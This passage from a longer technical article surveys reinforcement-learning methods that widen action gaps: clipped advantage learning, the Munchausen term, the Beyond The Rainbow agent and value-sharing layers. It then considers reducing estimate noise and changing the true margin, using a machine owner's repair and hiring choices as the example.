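Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, prove that a bound on the loss grows whenever the best action does not have the highest estimated value. To address this, they lower an action's value only when it is close to the highest estimate, since a gap that is already large has little need to be widened.

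They illustrate this with a chain of 11 states. The best policy is to move left towards a large reward, but smaller rewards on the right look more attractive at first.

| Update | Rounds until the policy was optimal | Average final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

The learner had a perfect model of the chain, so there were no model errors for a wider gap to protect against. The example therefore shows the downside of widening the gap but couldn't have shown a benefit.

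Clipping also helped in tests with neural networks. Across six small games, the average improvement over DQN was 45.7% with clipping and 20.3% without it. A rival method, Munchausen reinforcement learning, improved on DQN by 44.4%. With five runs per game, the difference between Munchausen and clipping is too small to show which is better.

### What current agents use

The Munchausen method adds ατ·ln π(a|s) to the reward, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. This probability is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so when τ is small, the extra term is close to α[Q(s, a) − V(s)], the term that advantage learning uses. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that adding this term also penalizes large changes in the policy from one update to the next.

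*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that includes this term and trains on a desktop PC in under 12 hours. The agent equalled or beat human experts on 52 of 60 Atari games. Its interquartile mean score, the average of the middle half of the results, was 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow, the older agent it builds on.

Clark and colleagues found that their agent had wider action gaps, but the Munchausen term is only one of its six additions to Rainbow. When they removed components one at a time, the larger neural network had the greatest effect on overall performance. The Munchausen term therefore explains only part of the agent's improvement.

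*Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) extends gap-widening updates to actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy alongside the value estimates. Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025), in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, report higher rewards with a gap-widening update on simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The weight on their gap-widening term must eventually fall to zero, which leaves the ordinary update. Any lasting benefit would therefore have to come from better learning during training, not from a permanently wider gap.

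A network can also learn wider gaps without a penalty on the lower-valued actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) adds a final layer that adds a multiple of the outputs' average to each output. If the network produces 3 and 1, and the multiple is 2, the layer adds 4 to each and returns 7 and 5, so the difference is still 2.

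The layer speeds up learning of the part of the value that all actions share. With two actions and a multiple of 2, an update that would have raised one action's value by 1 raises it by 5 and the other action's value by 4. On 57 Atari games, adding the layer to DQN improved overall performance, widened the action gaps and greatly reduced overestimation. The layer itself doesn't change the differences between action values, so the wider gaps may be partly a result of better learning as well as a cause of it.

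The alternative to widening the gap is to reduce the noise. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues for this because even estimates that are right on average lead to unstable choices when the gap is small. An agent that chooses badly also collects less useful data, which slows its learning. Halving the noise protects a choice as much as doubling the gap would, and the values remain estimates of future reward.

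### Changing the true margin

None of these algorithms changes what the actions are worth. Farahmand's result is that losses shrink quickly when small margins are rare. It concerns the true margins, so a learner can't satisfy its condition by widening the gaps between its estimates. The true margin changes only if the actions, the rewards or the circumstances change.

Changing the rewards is risky. A bonus of 2 for every repair would widen the owner's immediate margin from 0.8 to 2.8, but it would also lead her to repair machines when keeping them running was better by less than 2. Whoever sets such a bonus needs to already know which action is right.

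Removing a close competitor also widens the margin. If the owner ruled out the partial repair from the first section, the margin would return from 0.4 to 1. She would then be less likely to choose wrongly, but a wrong choice would be at least 1 worse than the best one.

A longer commitment can widen the margin without removing the best option. If the owner had to commit permanently to one rule for hiring mechanics, always hiring A would beat hiring B for good machines by 7.5, compared with 0.9 for a single month's choice. The right choice would be easier to identify, but she could no longer switch if A turned out to be unskilled.
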